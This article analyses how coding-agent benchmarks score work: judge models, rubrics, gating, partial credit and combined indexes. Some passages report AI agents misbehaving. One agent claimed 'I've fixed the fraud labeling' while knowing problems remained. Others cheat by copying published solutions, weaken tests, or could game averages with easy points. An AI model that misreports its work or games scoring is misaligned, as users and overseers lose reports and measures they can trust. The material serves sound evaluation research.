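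The reference can also raise an agent's score. In Django task 16877, SWE-Judge gave a patch 4 out of 4 with the reference, after identifying its logic as equivalent to the developers' fix. Without the reference it gave 1 out of 4, citing merge conflicts that the agent had left unresolved in a test file. Merge conflicts are places where Git could not combine two versions of a file and left both in, separated by markers. Guan and colleagues call this a cosmetic issue, but such markers normally stop a Python file from loading, so a maintainer would want them removed before merging the patch.

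### Changing the judge model

Guan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge model matters by having both Claude Opus 4.5, the usual judge, and GPT-5.4 score the same work on 414 benchmark tasks divided among the six coding models. The coding models ranked in the same order under both judges, and the solve rates differed by less than three percentage points.

| Work scored | Solve rate, Claude Opus 4.5 as judge | Solve rate, GPT-5.4 as judge |
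|---|---|---|
| Isolated task: environment | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Isolated task: code | 41.9% | 40.3% |
| Isolated task: tests | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| Full run | 6.3% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a third fewer runs than Claude Opus 4.5 did, so the two-point difference for full runs is large in relative terms.

Average scores may have shifted much more. These averages come from a check for whether Claude Opus 4.5 favours Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family. In full runs, Claude Opus 4.5's scores were higher than GPT-5.4's by 0.143 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by an average of 0.194 for the other five models. Neither these results nor those from the isolated tasks showed signs of favouritism.

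Guan and colleagues do not state the unit of the two full-run figures, which makes their size harder to interpret. If the figures are on the 0-to-1 scale used for most of the paper's scores, changing the judge moves the average by 14 to 19 points out of 100, while the three best coding models are within two points of one another. If they refer to the 12-point total, the shift is only 1.2 to 1.6 points out of 100. On the isolated tasks, the largest shift was 0.025.

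Until the unit is clear, it is safest to compare average scores only when the same judge model produced them. That may become difficult because SWE-Judge depends on a commercial model that its provider can update or withdraw. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to develop judges from models that anyone can download and keep unchanged.

### Disagreements with the script grader

SWE-Judge and the script graders disagreed 3,267 times. If those disagreements come from all the isolated runs of the six models, they affect about 37% of the runs. Guan and colleagues sort the disagreements by what they think went wrong with the script.

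| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The script was too strict | 1,176 | 36.0% |
| The evaluation process broke down | 1,072 | 32.8% |
| The script was too lenient | 882 | 27.0% |
| Other | 137 | 4.2% |

Language models helped with the sorting. Human reviewers examined only 371 cases and agreed with SWE-Judge in nearly all of them. Placing a case in any of the three main categories assumes that the script was at fault, so the table can't show how often SWE-Judge was at fault.

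The first category includes both correct patches that the script rejected and incomplete patches, like the one for PHPSpreadsheet. The script made no mistake on the incomplete ones, since pass/fail scoring doesn't allow partial credit.

SWE-Judge's score for one of the incomplete patches is hard to reconcile with its published scale, as with the Vuls and coreutils tests. The task was to let users of the web browser qutebrowser complete file paths in the address bar. The agent's patch handled all the main kinds of path but missed minor edge cases, and SWE-Judge gave it 0.75. A patch that fails a target test can't score above 0.5 on the scale, so either SWE-Judge scored this patch too high, or the patch passed every target test and the script was wrong to reject it as incomplete.

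Better scripts would remove many of the cases in the other two categories, including those from Lucene and Django. The main exception is a test that covers too few scenarios, like the one for coreutils. Detecting that problem takes a judge or a set of mutants.

### Judges that run nothing

Some judges score a patch only by reading it. They don't need a working environment for each project, which makes them cheaper and easier to use on private code. The main difficulty is deciding what to look for, since a general instruction such as "check that the fix is complete" leaves much of that decision to the judge.

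Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, address this by having an agent write a new rubric for every task. SWE-Judge, by contrast, applies the same general scale to all tasks. Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, has two stages:

1. An agent explores the repository as it stood before the fix and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria. It does not see the reference patch or any patch that it will later help to score. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential).
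2. A language model reads the issue, the patch and the criteria, and decides whether the patch meets each one.

The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

For example, if a rubric has four criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 1, a patch that misses only one of the essential criteria (weight 3) scores 6/9, or 0.67.

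The criteria fall into four groups: whether the patch changes the right parts of the code, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and whether the new code should behave correctly when it runs. Reading the repository makes the criteria more specific. An agent that hadn't read it wrote that a patch should target the code that handles certain operators, but when given the repository, the agent named the class and the method to add. More specific criteria are easier to judge, but they can also exclude other correct solutions.

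Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics as a way to choose between patches. They had two models each produce 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified, then compared several methods of picking a correct one. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the chosen patch passed the reference tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
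| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| A language model's direct judgement | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubrics close 56% to 63% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. They also beat agent-written tests, even though running tests gives more direct evidence. TestPrism showed that agents' tests often reject correct code. Access to the repository accounts for part of the rubrics' advantage, since the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points when the rubric's author saw only the issue.

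Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. Their company, Faros AI, wants the score to measure how good a patch is, as well as to pick the best of several. They instruct the agent to write criteria that any correct solution could meet, and they hide the weights from the judge. They set the approximate number of criteria from the length of the reference patch, and the agent learns nothing else about that patch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.4 judged 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems.

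The score usually ranks patches correctly. When one patch passes a task's reference tests and another fails them, the passing patch gets the higher score 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure, called AUROC, was slightly higher, at 83.8%, on tasks that Gerek and colleagues had not used to tune their instructions. Results varied widely between tasks. The score ordered the patches perfectly on 27% of tasks and did no better than guessing on 9%.

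More surprisingly, when Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems by the average rubric score of only their failing patches, the order almost matched the ranking by solve rate (rank correlation 0.968, where 1 means the same order). This suggests that better systems also fail by smaller margins, although their wrong patches might instead just look more convincing to a judge. The test results give some support to the first explanation. Among the weakest system's failing patches, 3.8% passed at least some of the target tests, compared with 29.8% for the strongest.

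### What reading alone gets wrong

The scores are much less reliable as absolute measures. The developers' own patches average only 0.814, and 11.8% of them meet every criterion. A solve rate like SWE-Cycle's, which counts only full marks, would therefore be almost meaningless with these rubrics. Judging a patch again with the same rubric changes its score little, but having the agent write a new rubric changes it by 0.11 on average, so two patches' scores are comparable only if they were judged with the same rubric.

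Some scoring errors happen because the judge doesn't run the code. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though a malformed line in it stopped the package from importing. A syntax checker would have caught this fault, but others appear only when the program runs. SWE-Judge is able to run the program and can catch such faults only when it does so.

Other errors occur in the judging itself. One Django task was to set a new default value for file permissions, which requires changing one setting. Four systems submitted patches that made only this change, but three of the patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

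The rubric was sometimes right when the tests were wrong. Another Django issue reported a crash when a user entered an impossibly large year. Most systems handled the error the same way as other bad dates, and nine of these patches scored 1.0. All nine failed the reference tests, which require the exact text `0-0-0`, although the issue never mentions it.

Rubrics can also find faults that the tests miss. In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset chart could cause a crash. One patch prevented the crash by giving the inset a size of zero when the normal calculation was impossible. It passed the reference tests, but the inset was no longer positioned correctly in the saved figure, and the rubric has a criterion for the inset's position. The same rubric shows the method's main weakness, because it requires the patch to set a particular variable in a particular method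 even though other fixes are possible.

It is unclear how often such objections are justified. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review 100 tasks for cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classed 54% of the objections as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or mistaken. These labels also come from a language model, so they are only a rough guide.

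These rubrics are cheap enough to use alongside tests. In both studies, a rubric cost about $0.25, and judging a patch cost half a cent or less. SWE-Judge has to investigate each submission separately, while one rubric can be used for every patch for the same task, so rubrics are well suited to comparing many patches. A team that needs to know whether a particular patch works still has to run it.

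## Combining the scores into one number

SWE-Judge gives each full run six marks of 0, 1 or 2, but a leaderboard ranks models by a single figure. Benchmarks use three main rules to combine marks into that figure.

The average counts every point equally:

average = points earned / 12

The conjunction accepts only perfect work:

solved = 1 if points earned = 12, otherwise 0

Gating treats some criteria as essential and gives weighted partial credit for the rest:

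score = 0 if the run fails any gating criterion, otherwise w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the share of marks the run earned on one part of the work, w is the weight of that part, and the weights add up to 1. Guan and colleagues report the average and the solve rate, which is the share of runs that satisfy the conjunction. They do not use gating, but FrontierCode does, through its blockers.

The table applies all three rules to three full runs from SWE-Cycle. The gate in the last column is hypothetical. It requires full marks for the code and uses equal weights.

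| Run | Environment | Tests | Code | Average | Conjunction | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.917 |
| Open Library, Qwen-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| NodeBB, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

The Open Library and NodeBB runs are one point apart under the average, and all three runs fail under the conjunction. Only the gate separates the runs with correct code from the one that left users' images on the disk.

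### How one mark affects another

The six marks are not independent, because SWE-Judge scores a full run in a fixed order:

1. It reads the files and gives all three static scores. Nothing that happens later changes them.
2. It gives the dynamic score for the environment. If this is 0, it stops, and the tests and the code both get a dynamic score of 0.
3. Otherwise it runs the agent's tests with and without the fix, and gives the dynamic score for tests.
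4. If the agent's tests are poor, it improves them with the help of the developers' tests.
5. It runs the code against the agent's tests, or the improved version, and gives the dynamic score for code.

A run whose environment never starts can therefore still earn 6 of 12 points, two for each static score. The total still reflects that the code looked right, but 50% is a generous mark for a program that nobody has seen run. The run also loses six points for a single fault, because that fault removes the dynamic marks for all three dimensions.

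An agent that sets up a perfect environment and writes good tests but leaves the program unchanged can score slightly higher, earning seven points on the published scale: four for the environment, two static points for the tests, and one dynamic point because the tests fail both times.

The stopping rule is also narrow. In the Open Library run, the environment still got a dynamic score of 1 despite the failed import, so SWE-Judge continued and gave the code full marks. The run lost only two points for its faulty environment.

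Improving poor tests keeps a correct patch from losing marks because the agent's tests were useless. But it also means that SWE-Judge holds patches to different standards. If two agents submit the same incomplete patch, the one with passable tests may get full dynamic marks for code. The one with poor tests loses marks for the tests and also for the code, because the improved tests expose the gap in the patch.

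### What an average can hide

Suppose a share p of the runs earn full marks. These runs contribute p to the average. Each of the others earns between 0 and 11 points, so

p ≤ average ≤ p + (1 − p) × 11/12

If no run is perfect, p is 0 and the upper limit is 11/12, or 91.7%. A model could reach that average by missing a single point on every task, without solving any of them. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest solve rate that an average allows:

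p ≥ 12 × average − 11

An average of 95% guarantees a solve rate of at least 40%, but an agent can average up to 91.7% without solving any tasks. On the isolated tasks, which have only four points, it can average up to 75% without solving any. A finer scale gives more detail about incomplete work, but the same high average guarantees a lower solve rate.

All six models are well below 91.7% on full runs. The last column follows from the two before it.

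| Model | Average score (%) | Solve rate (%) | Average points in unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5 | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 74.4 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Kimi-K2.5 has a far higher average score than MiniMax-M2.7 but about half its solve rate. Kimi-K2.5 usually gets most of a task right but almost never all of it, while MiniMax-M2.7 fails badly on most tasks and occasionally gets everything right.

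The reversal depends on few runs. MiniMax-M2.7 solved 21 tasks and Kimi-K2.5 about ten, a difference just inside the margin of error. The difference comes entirely from the SWE-bench Verified tasks, where MiniMax-M2.7 solved 8.4% and Kimi-K2.5 only 0.4%, a gap too large to be chance. Kimi-K2.5 had the higher solve rate on the other two sources. A small fault that recurs in nearly every run would explain the 0.4%. The fault is likely in the environment, where Kimi-K2.5's static score was 65.9%, compared with about 85% or more for the four models above it.

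### Whether partial credit separates models better

Partial credit should make it easier to tell models apart, because each run supplies more information than a pass or a fail. Guan and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals for both measures on each source of tasks, so readers can check this. A rough test is to treat two models as separated if the gap between their scores exceeds √(a² + b²), where a and b are their margins of error. With six models, there are 15 pairs to test.

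| Source of tasks | Number of tasks | Pairs separated by average score | Pairs separated by solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 225 | 12 | 10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 203 | 11 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 61 | 9 | 0 |
| All three | 489 | 32 of 45 | 17 of 45 |

The average separates nearly twice as many pairs of models as the solve rate does. Its advantage is greatest where there are few tasks and few solved runs. On the Multilingual tasks, all six solve rates lie between 1.6% and 10.2%, with margins of error of four to eight points, so they are almost no help in telling which model is better.

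Among the three leading models, however, neither the average nor the solve rate separates any pair on any source. The average has narrower intervals, but the gaps between models are also smaller. On the Verified tasks, the averages of GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 span 2.0 points, with margins of about two points each. Their solve rates span 7.1 points, with margins of about five. The solve rate comes closer to separating GLM-5.1 from GPT-5.4, with a gap of 7.1 points against the 7.2 the test requires. The gap in the average is 1.6 points, and the test requires 2.4.

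Narrow intervals also don't determine which measure to use. On the Verified tasks, both measures clearly separate Kimi-K2.5 from MiniMax-M2.7 but rank them in opposite order. More precision can't resolve that disagreement, because one measures how much of the work a model gets right and the other measures how often it finishes.

The test is approximate. All the models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably separate more pairs. But the intervals leave out the judge's errors, and changing the judge model may have shifted average scores much more than solve rates.

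### Gating in sudo L7

A gate limits how far good marks on some criteria can make up for a poor mark on another. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a benchmark of 60 tasks from Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Senior engineers wrote the tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as "Make this faster". The right response may be a patch, a plan, or an explanation of why the obvious change would be a mistake.

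Each task has a hidden rubric. The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria in total, with a median of 22 per task. The task's author assigns a severity to every criterion except those that earn extra credit.

| Severity | Meaning | Criteria | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task | 69 | Yes |
| Critical | Missing it sinks the work | 305 | Yes |
| Major | Missing it may sink the work | 632 | No |
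| Minor | Worth getting right, but rarely decisive | 191 | No |
| None (extra credit) | Goes beyond the request | 90 | No |

An attempt passes only if it fully meets every gating criterion for its task. The leaderboard shows the share of attempts that pass, so only the benchmark's 374 gating criteria affect it. The benchmark also calculates a weighted score with partial credit, but the leaderboard doesn't include it.

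Requiring an agent to meet only the gating criteria makes a large difference. A task has about six gating criteria on average, and about 20 criteria with a severity. If an agent had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all six 53% of the time, but all 20 only 12% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but solve rates still depend on how many criteria must be met, which makes them hard to compare across benchmarks. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led sudo L7 in November 2026 with 52.2%, but this score isn't comparable to GLM-5.1's 13.5% on SWE-Cycle's full runs, because the models, the tasks, and the number and kind of requirements all differ.

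More than half of the gating criteria (203 of 374) concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, with a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and Opus had seen the code for it. A rubric for environment, tests and code might well have scored this work highly. The sudo L7 rubric checks whether the agent points out the existing feature and asks what the user needs.

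In another task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Opus repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because it began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when it knew that some problems remained. An average would probably have favoured Opus for the extra repairs. Whether the gate is better than an average here depends on how the user would act on the report. Someone who believed it might train a model on bad labels.

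The gate also makes the choice of severity very important, as the `LOG_WARNING()` task showed for FrontierCode. A second engineer reviews each sudo L7 task, but Heiner and colleagues do not report how often two engineers would independently give a criterion the same severity.

The benchmark reduces the damage from a bad choice by applying the pass rule after grading. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, records pass, partial or fail for every criterion without seeing the severities. If an author later decides that a critical criterion should have been major, Heiner and colleagues can recalculate every old result without grading the attempts again. Hiding the severities also prevents the grader from being lenient about a criterion because failing it would fail the whole attempt.

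### Partial credit from tests in ProgramBench

A conjunction gives no information when every model scores zero. This happened in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which has 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program. The agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. It can run the program to see what it does, and may write its own version in any language. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

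Hidden tests check whether the new program gives the same output as the original and has the same effects on files. The number of tests per task ranges from 224 to 14,645, with a median of 770. Yang and colleagues report three measures:

- the share of tasks on which the program passes every test, which is the main result
- the share on which it passes at least 95% of the tests
- the fraction of tests passed on each task

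None of the nine models tested in spring 2026 fully solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models scored zero on both measures, so only the fraction of tests passed distinguished them. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) reported the first solved task, which GPT-5.5 completed at two reasoning efforts, once in C and once in Python.

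A full solution is a very demanding standard with so many tests. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. The 95% threshold is much more lenient, because a program can fail 38 tests and still reach it.

Yang and colleagues warn that the fraction of tests passed is useful only for comparing models, because one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw and the fraction doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works.

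Partial credit also requires that a worthless program score close to zero. Yang and colleagues measured how many tests a trivially wrong program would pass. When an agent wrote the tests without quality checks, the program passed 18.5% of them on average, because some tests checked only that it exited normally. Automatically flagging weak tests and making the agent revise them cut this to 3.7%. Finally, they deleted the tests that a dummy program still passed. Without these steps, the weak tests would have inflated every model's score.

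The fraction also doesn't measure how well the agent built the program. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had three files, compared with 15 in the original projects. John Yang, the lead author, told the data company Snorkel AI that a model scoring 80% by writing everything in single Python files would have achieved something meaningful, "but we can ask more out of the models".

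### Averaging unlike scores

An index combines whole benchmarks, which may each use a different rule. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that weights three benchmarks equally: its version of FrontierCode; Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line; and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which consists of questions about how a repository's code behaves. The table shows version 2.1, from November 2026.

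| Benchmark | Tasks | Score for one attempt | Most that one task can add to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | 0 if a blocker fails, otherwise 70% to 100% | 0.25 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 0 or 100% | 0.51 points |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 100% if the answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 0.27 points |

A point means different things on different benchmarks. A score of 42% on Terminal-Bench means that 42% of attempts passed. On FrontierCode, the same score could mean that 42% of attempts passed with top marks, or that 60% passed with the minimum mark of 70%. An agent can therefore raise its FrontierCode score, but not its Terminal-Bench score, by writing tidier patches without passing more tasks. Weighting the benchmarks equally also makes each Terminal-Bench task count twice as much as a FrontierCode task.

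Strength on one benchmark can make up for weakness on another. An agent that scores 30%, 70% and 50% has the same index value as one that scores 50% on all three, though a team that wants mergeable patches should prefer the second. For this reason, Artificial Analysis advises readers to look at the separate results.

A change in a scoring rule can also move the index when the agents stay the same. Until July 2026, SWE-Atlas-QnA gave an answer partial credit for each criterion it met. Since then, an answer has had to meet every criterion to get credit. The benchmark has 1,306 criteria, or about 10.5 per task. An agent that met each criterion with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, would score about 95% under the old rule and about 58% under the new one. Its index would fall by 12 points, although its answers were just as good. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of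 the index between May and November 2026, so scores from different dates are comparable only within the same version.

Zeros also have several causes. An attempt scores zero if the agent fails the task, runs out of time or refuses on safety grounds. On FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, it also scores zero if the agent cheats, for example by copying a published solution. Artificial Analysis reports refusals and cheating separately, which helps because a buyer would treat a cautious agent very differently from a dishonest one.

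### Choosing the weights and the rule

In most of these benchmarks, the people who design the scoring also choose the weights. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. In it, agents built 20 software projects, mostly in C++. Tests provide 80% of the score, and a review of whether the code follows the project's rules, such as a ban on certain libraries, provides the other 20%. The paper reports both parts, so anyone can recalculate the results with different weights. The table compares the paper's weights with an equal split for five of the 16 combinations of agent program and model.

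| Program and model | Tests | Review | Score at 80/20 | Rank | Score at 50/50 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 1 | 79.5 | 1= |
| Cursor, Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 86.5 | 75.3 | 2 | 79.5 | 1= |
| Augment, GPT-5 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 3 | 72.7 | 9 |
| Augment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1 | 86.3 | 70.1 | 6 | 76.2 | 4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 89.3 | 68.9 | 7 | 76.5 | 3 |

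With equal weights, the two leaders tie, Augment with GPT-5 drops from third place to ninth, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from seventh to third. With only 20 projects and one run of each, many of the gaps between scores are probably within the margin of error, which is another reason not to rely much on the ranking.

Choosing equal weights is also a judgement. SWE-Cycle gives the environment the same weight as the code, although a project's maintainers merge the code and tests and have no use for the agent's container. If only the code counted, GPT-5.4 would move from third place to first on full runs, but its 75.9% would still be too close to GLM-5.1's 75.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 75.5% to rank the three models.

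The best rule depends on the result's intended use. A company that wants to release an agent's work without review needs to know how often everything essential is right, so it should use a conjunction or a gate. A gate is usually better, as long as someone who knows the project has chosen the essential criteria, because a full conjunction also rejects work for trivial faults, as it did with the Flipt run.

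If a developer will check and finish the work, an average is more useful, since a run with 9 of 12 points is normally a better place to start than one with 4. But the average measures quality, and the developer may care most about time. The problem behind a missing point might take a minute to fix or a whole day.

Partial credit is also the practical choice for tracking models that rarely finish a task, as ProgramBench found. But developers may start training models to raise the average itself. A model can raise its SWE-Cycle average by earning easy points for environments and tidy files while its fixes remain incomplete.

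Publishing the separate scores lets readers combine them by their own rule, if the scores are detailed enough. Each model's average score on every dimension is enough to recalculate the overall average under any weights. To apply a gate or a conjunction, readers need the scores for each run, because averages don't show whether a model's faults are concentrated in a few runs or spread over all of them.

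## What separate scores showed about full runs

Guan and colleagues gave the six models all 489 tasks as full runs, with a three-hour limit on each run. GLM-5.1 did best but solved only 13.5%. The time limit was probably not the main obstacle, since the median run lasted between 6 and 30 minutes, depending on the model.

These results apply to the models running inside the agent program OpenCode. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists results for nine agent programs that all ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, with success rates from 58.0% to 79.8%. The six models might have had different weak points in a different program.

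### The six scores

The table shows the share of available marks that three of the models earned in full runs, in percent.

| Model | Environment, static | Environment, dynamic | Code, static | Code, dynamic | Tests, static | Tests, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 97.6 | 61.4 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 81.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.9 | 96.7 | 61.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 46.0 | 55.8 | 31.7 | 43.4 | 26.4 | 35.8 |

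Claude Sonnet 4.6's environments nearly always start. Its average environment score of 97.6% is possible only if at least 95% of its runs earned full dynamic marks for the environment. Its code usually passes the tests SWE-Judge runs on it. Most of the marks it loses are in the static scores for code and tests, where SWE-Judge reads the work and compares it with the developers' own. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pattern of scores.

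For all six models, the dynamic score was higher than the static score on every dimension, but on the isolated code task the static score was higher for all six.

### Full runs compared with isolated tasks

Here are Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in both settings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Static, isolated | Static, full run | Dynamic, isolated | Dynamic, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
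| Environment | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Code | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Tests | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The dynamic score for code changes the most, rising by 0.30 to 0.37 for every model except MiniMax-M2.7, which stays at 0.43. The static score for code falls for every model except Qwen-3.5, which stays at 0.56. The static score for tests falls for all six models, by 0.08 to 0.26.

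Guan and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model earned full marks for a dimension in only one of the two settings. In the table, a task is "lost" if the model earned full marks only on the isolated task, and "gained" if it earned them only in the full run.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, lost | 73 | 51 | 55 | 169 | 112 | 42 |
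| Environment, gained | 31 | 75 | 59 | 31 | 67 | 64 |
| Code, lost | 92 | 83 | 101 | 78 | 95 | 81 |
| Code, gained | 23 | 33 | 46 | 26 | 9 | 28 |
| Tests, lost | 193 | 158 | 111 | 177 | 134 | 149 |
| Tests, gained | 27 | 40 | 56 | 26 | 17 | 26 |

The rows add up to 530 tasks lost and 165 gained for code, and 922 lost and 192 gained for tests. The paper's totals are somewhat lower than the sums of its per-model figures, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Every model lost more code tasks than it gained, even though most dynamic scores for code rose sharply. Of the code tasks that the three leading models lost, between 85% and 98% kept full dynamic marks and dropped only static ones.

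Guan and colleagues attribute the pattern for code to what the agent can observe. In a full run, the agent writes code, runs it, sees what fails and fixes it. This improves how the program works, but the agent gets no similar signal that its repeated patching is making the code's structure worse.

The three leading models' tests mostly detect a missing fix but cover fewer of the cases that the developers tested. These models earned over 81% of the dynamic marks for tests, and a test that passes with or without the fix earns none. That doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that models write trivial tests that pass on their own code in order to finish quickly.

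The full run also makes test-writing harder. In the isolated task, the agent can read the developers' fix and see which cases matter. In a full run it has only its own fix, so it can easily miss the same case in both the code and the tests, as happened with account deletion in NodeBB. Agents may also put less work into each stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median output was 11,000 tokens for a full run, while its medians for the three isolated tasks add up to 15,800. The other five models wrote less in full runs too.

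### Failures in several parts at once

Most unsolved runs have faults in both the code and the tests, or in those two and the environment. Faults in only one part are much less common. Guan and colleagues interpret this as a cascade, where a failure at one stage causes failures at the others.

Much of the pattern would appear even if faults in one part did not cause faults in another. The counts of lost and gained tasks imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks in full runs for about 70% of environments, 26% of code changes and 33% of test suites. If these three results were unrelated, about two thirds of its unsolved runs would still have faults in two or more parts, because faults in code and tests are so common.

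If the three results were independent, multiplying their shares would give a solve rate of 6%, but the actual rate was 12.3%. Success in one part therefore goes with success in the others, though a cascade is only one possible reason. Issues also vary in difficulty, and a model that misreads an issue will probably get both the code and the tests wrong. Broken environments can't explain many of the leading models' joint failures, because those models' environments nearly always start. Broken environments matter more for MiniMax-M2.7, since SWE-Judge automatically gives code and tests no dynamic marks when the environment doesn't start.

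Another benchmark, *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence of a cascade. It gave ten agents 73 tasks, each extending one feature over 2 to 10 stages, with the agent always building on its own code. Agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% after a failed one. The gap was almost as large between agents on the same stage of the same task (72.6% against 29.0%), so harder tasks don't explain it, although differences in ability between agents may account for some of it. The paper traced 72.9% of the failures at later stages at least partly to a fault from an earlier stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

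### Removing one stage

To see how the stages depend on one another, Guan and colleagues removed one stage at a time from the full run and scored the other two. Both remaining scores fell in every case. Removing the test stage severely lowered the environment and code scores, and the researchers conclude that an agent's ability to check its own work is critical to its overall success.

The drop in the environment score supports this conclusion, because that score doesn't depend on the agent's tests. An agent that never has to run a test has less reason to find and fix a faulty installation.

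The drop in the code score is harder to interpret. SWE-Judge normally runs the code against the agent's own tests, repaired if necessary. If the agent writes none, the published procedure leaves only the developers' tests, which are usually more demanding, so the same patch could score lower.

### Better code or easier marking

The same problem affects the comparison between isolated tasks and full runs, because SWE-Judge uses different scales in the two settings. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a resolution rate as a useful signal under a fixed protocol, but here the protocol changes along with the task.

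In a full run, an environment can earn full dynamic marks even if no test passes, and this alone could raise dynamic scores. The static scales for the environment are nearly the same in both settings, and no model improved by more than three points on them.

For code, a patch that fails only some of its target tests scores at least one point higher on the looser full-run scale than on the isolated scale. A patch that breaks an existing feature the agent's own tests don't cover gets 1 on the isolated scale and may get 2 in a full run.

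By a rough calculation, the change in marking could in principle explain all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from an average of 0.57 on the isolated code task to 0.90 in full runs. Its average and solve rate on the isolated task imply that between 26% and 43% of its patches got a dynamic score of 0. If every imperfect patch moved up by one mark, the average would rise to between 0.79 and 0.87. Some patches could gain two marks, if the agent's tests missed the fault entirely, and this could account for the rest. How much of the rise the change does explain depends on how often patches moved up, which can't be worked out from the published averages.

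Agents' own tests are a weak check. In FeatureArc, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Passing the agent's own tests was therefore hardly informative. Even among stages where the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, only 54.9% passed the hidden tests. Wang and colleagues point out that a test can target the right behaviour but expect the wrong result. SWE-Judge reduces this problem by repairing tests it rates as poor, but it recorded writing its own evaluation script in only about a third of full runs.

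The static scores are another reason for doubt. They partly measure whether a fix is complete, so they should have risen if running and repairing had made many more patches work properly, but they fell slightly. However, the static scale for code is stricter in full runs, where full marks require minimal changes and a close match to the developers' approach. The stricter static scale and the looser dynamic one both shift scores in the directions Guan and colleagues observed.

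### Evidence from experiments with fixed tests

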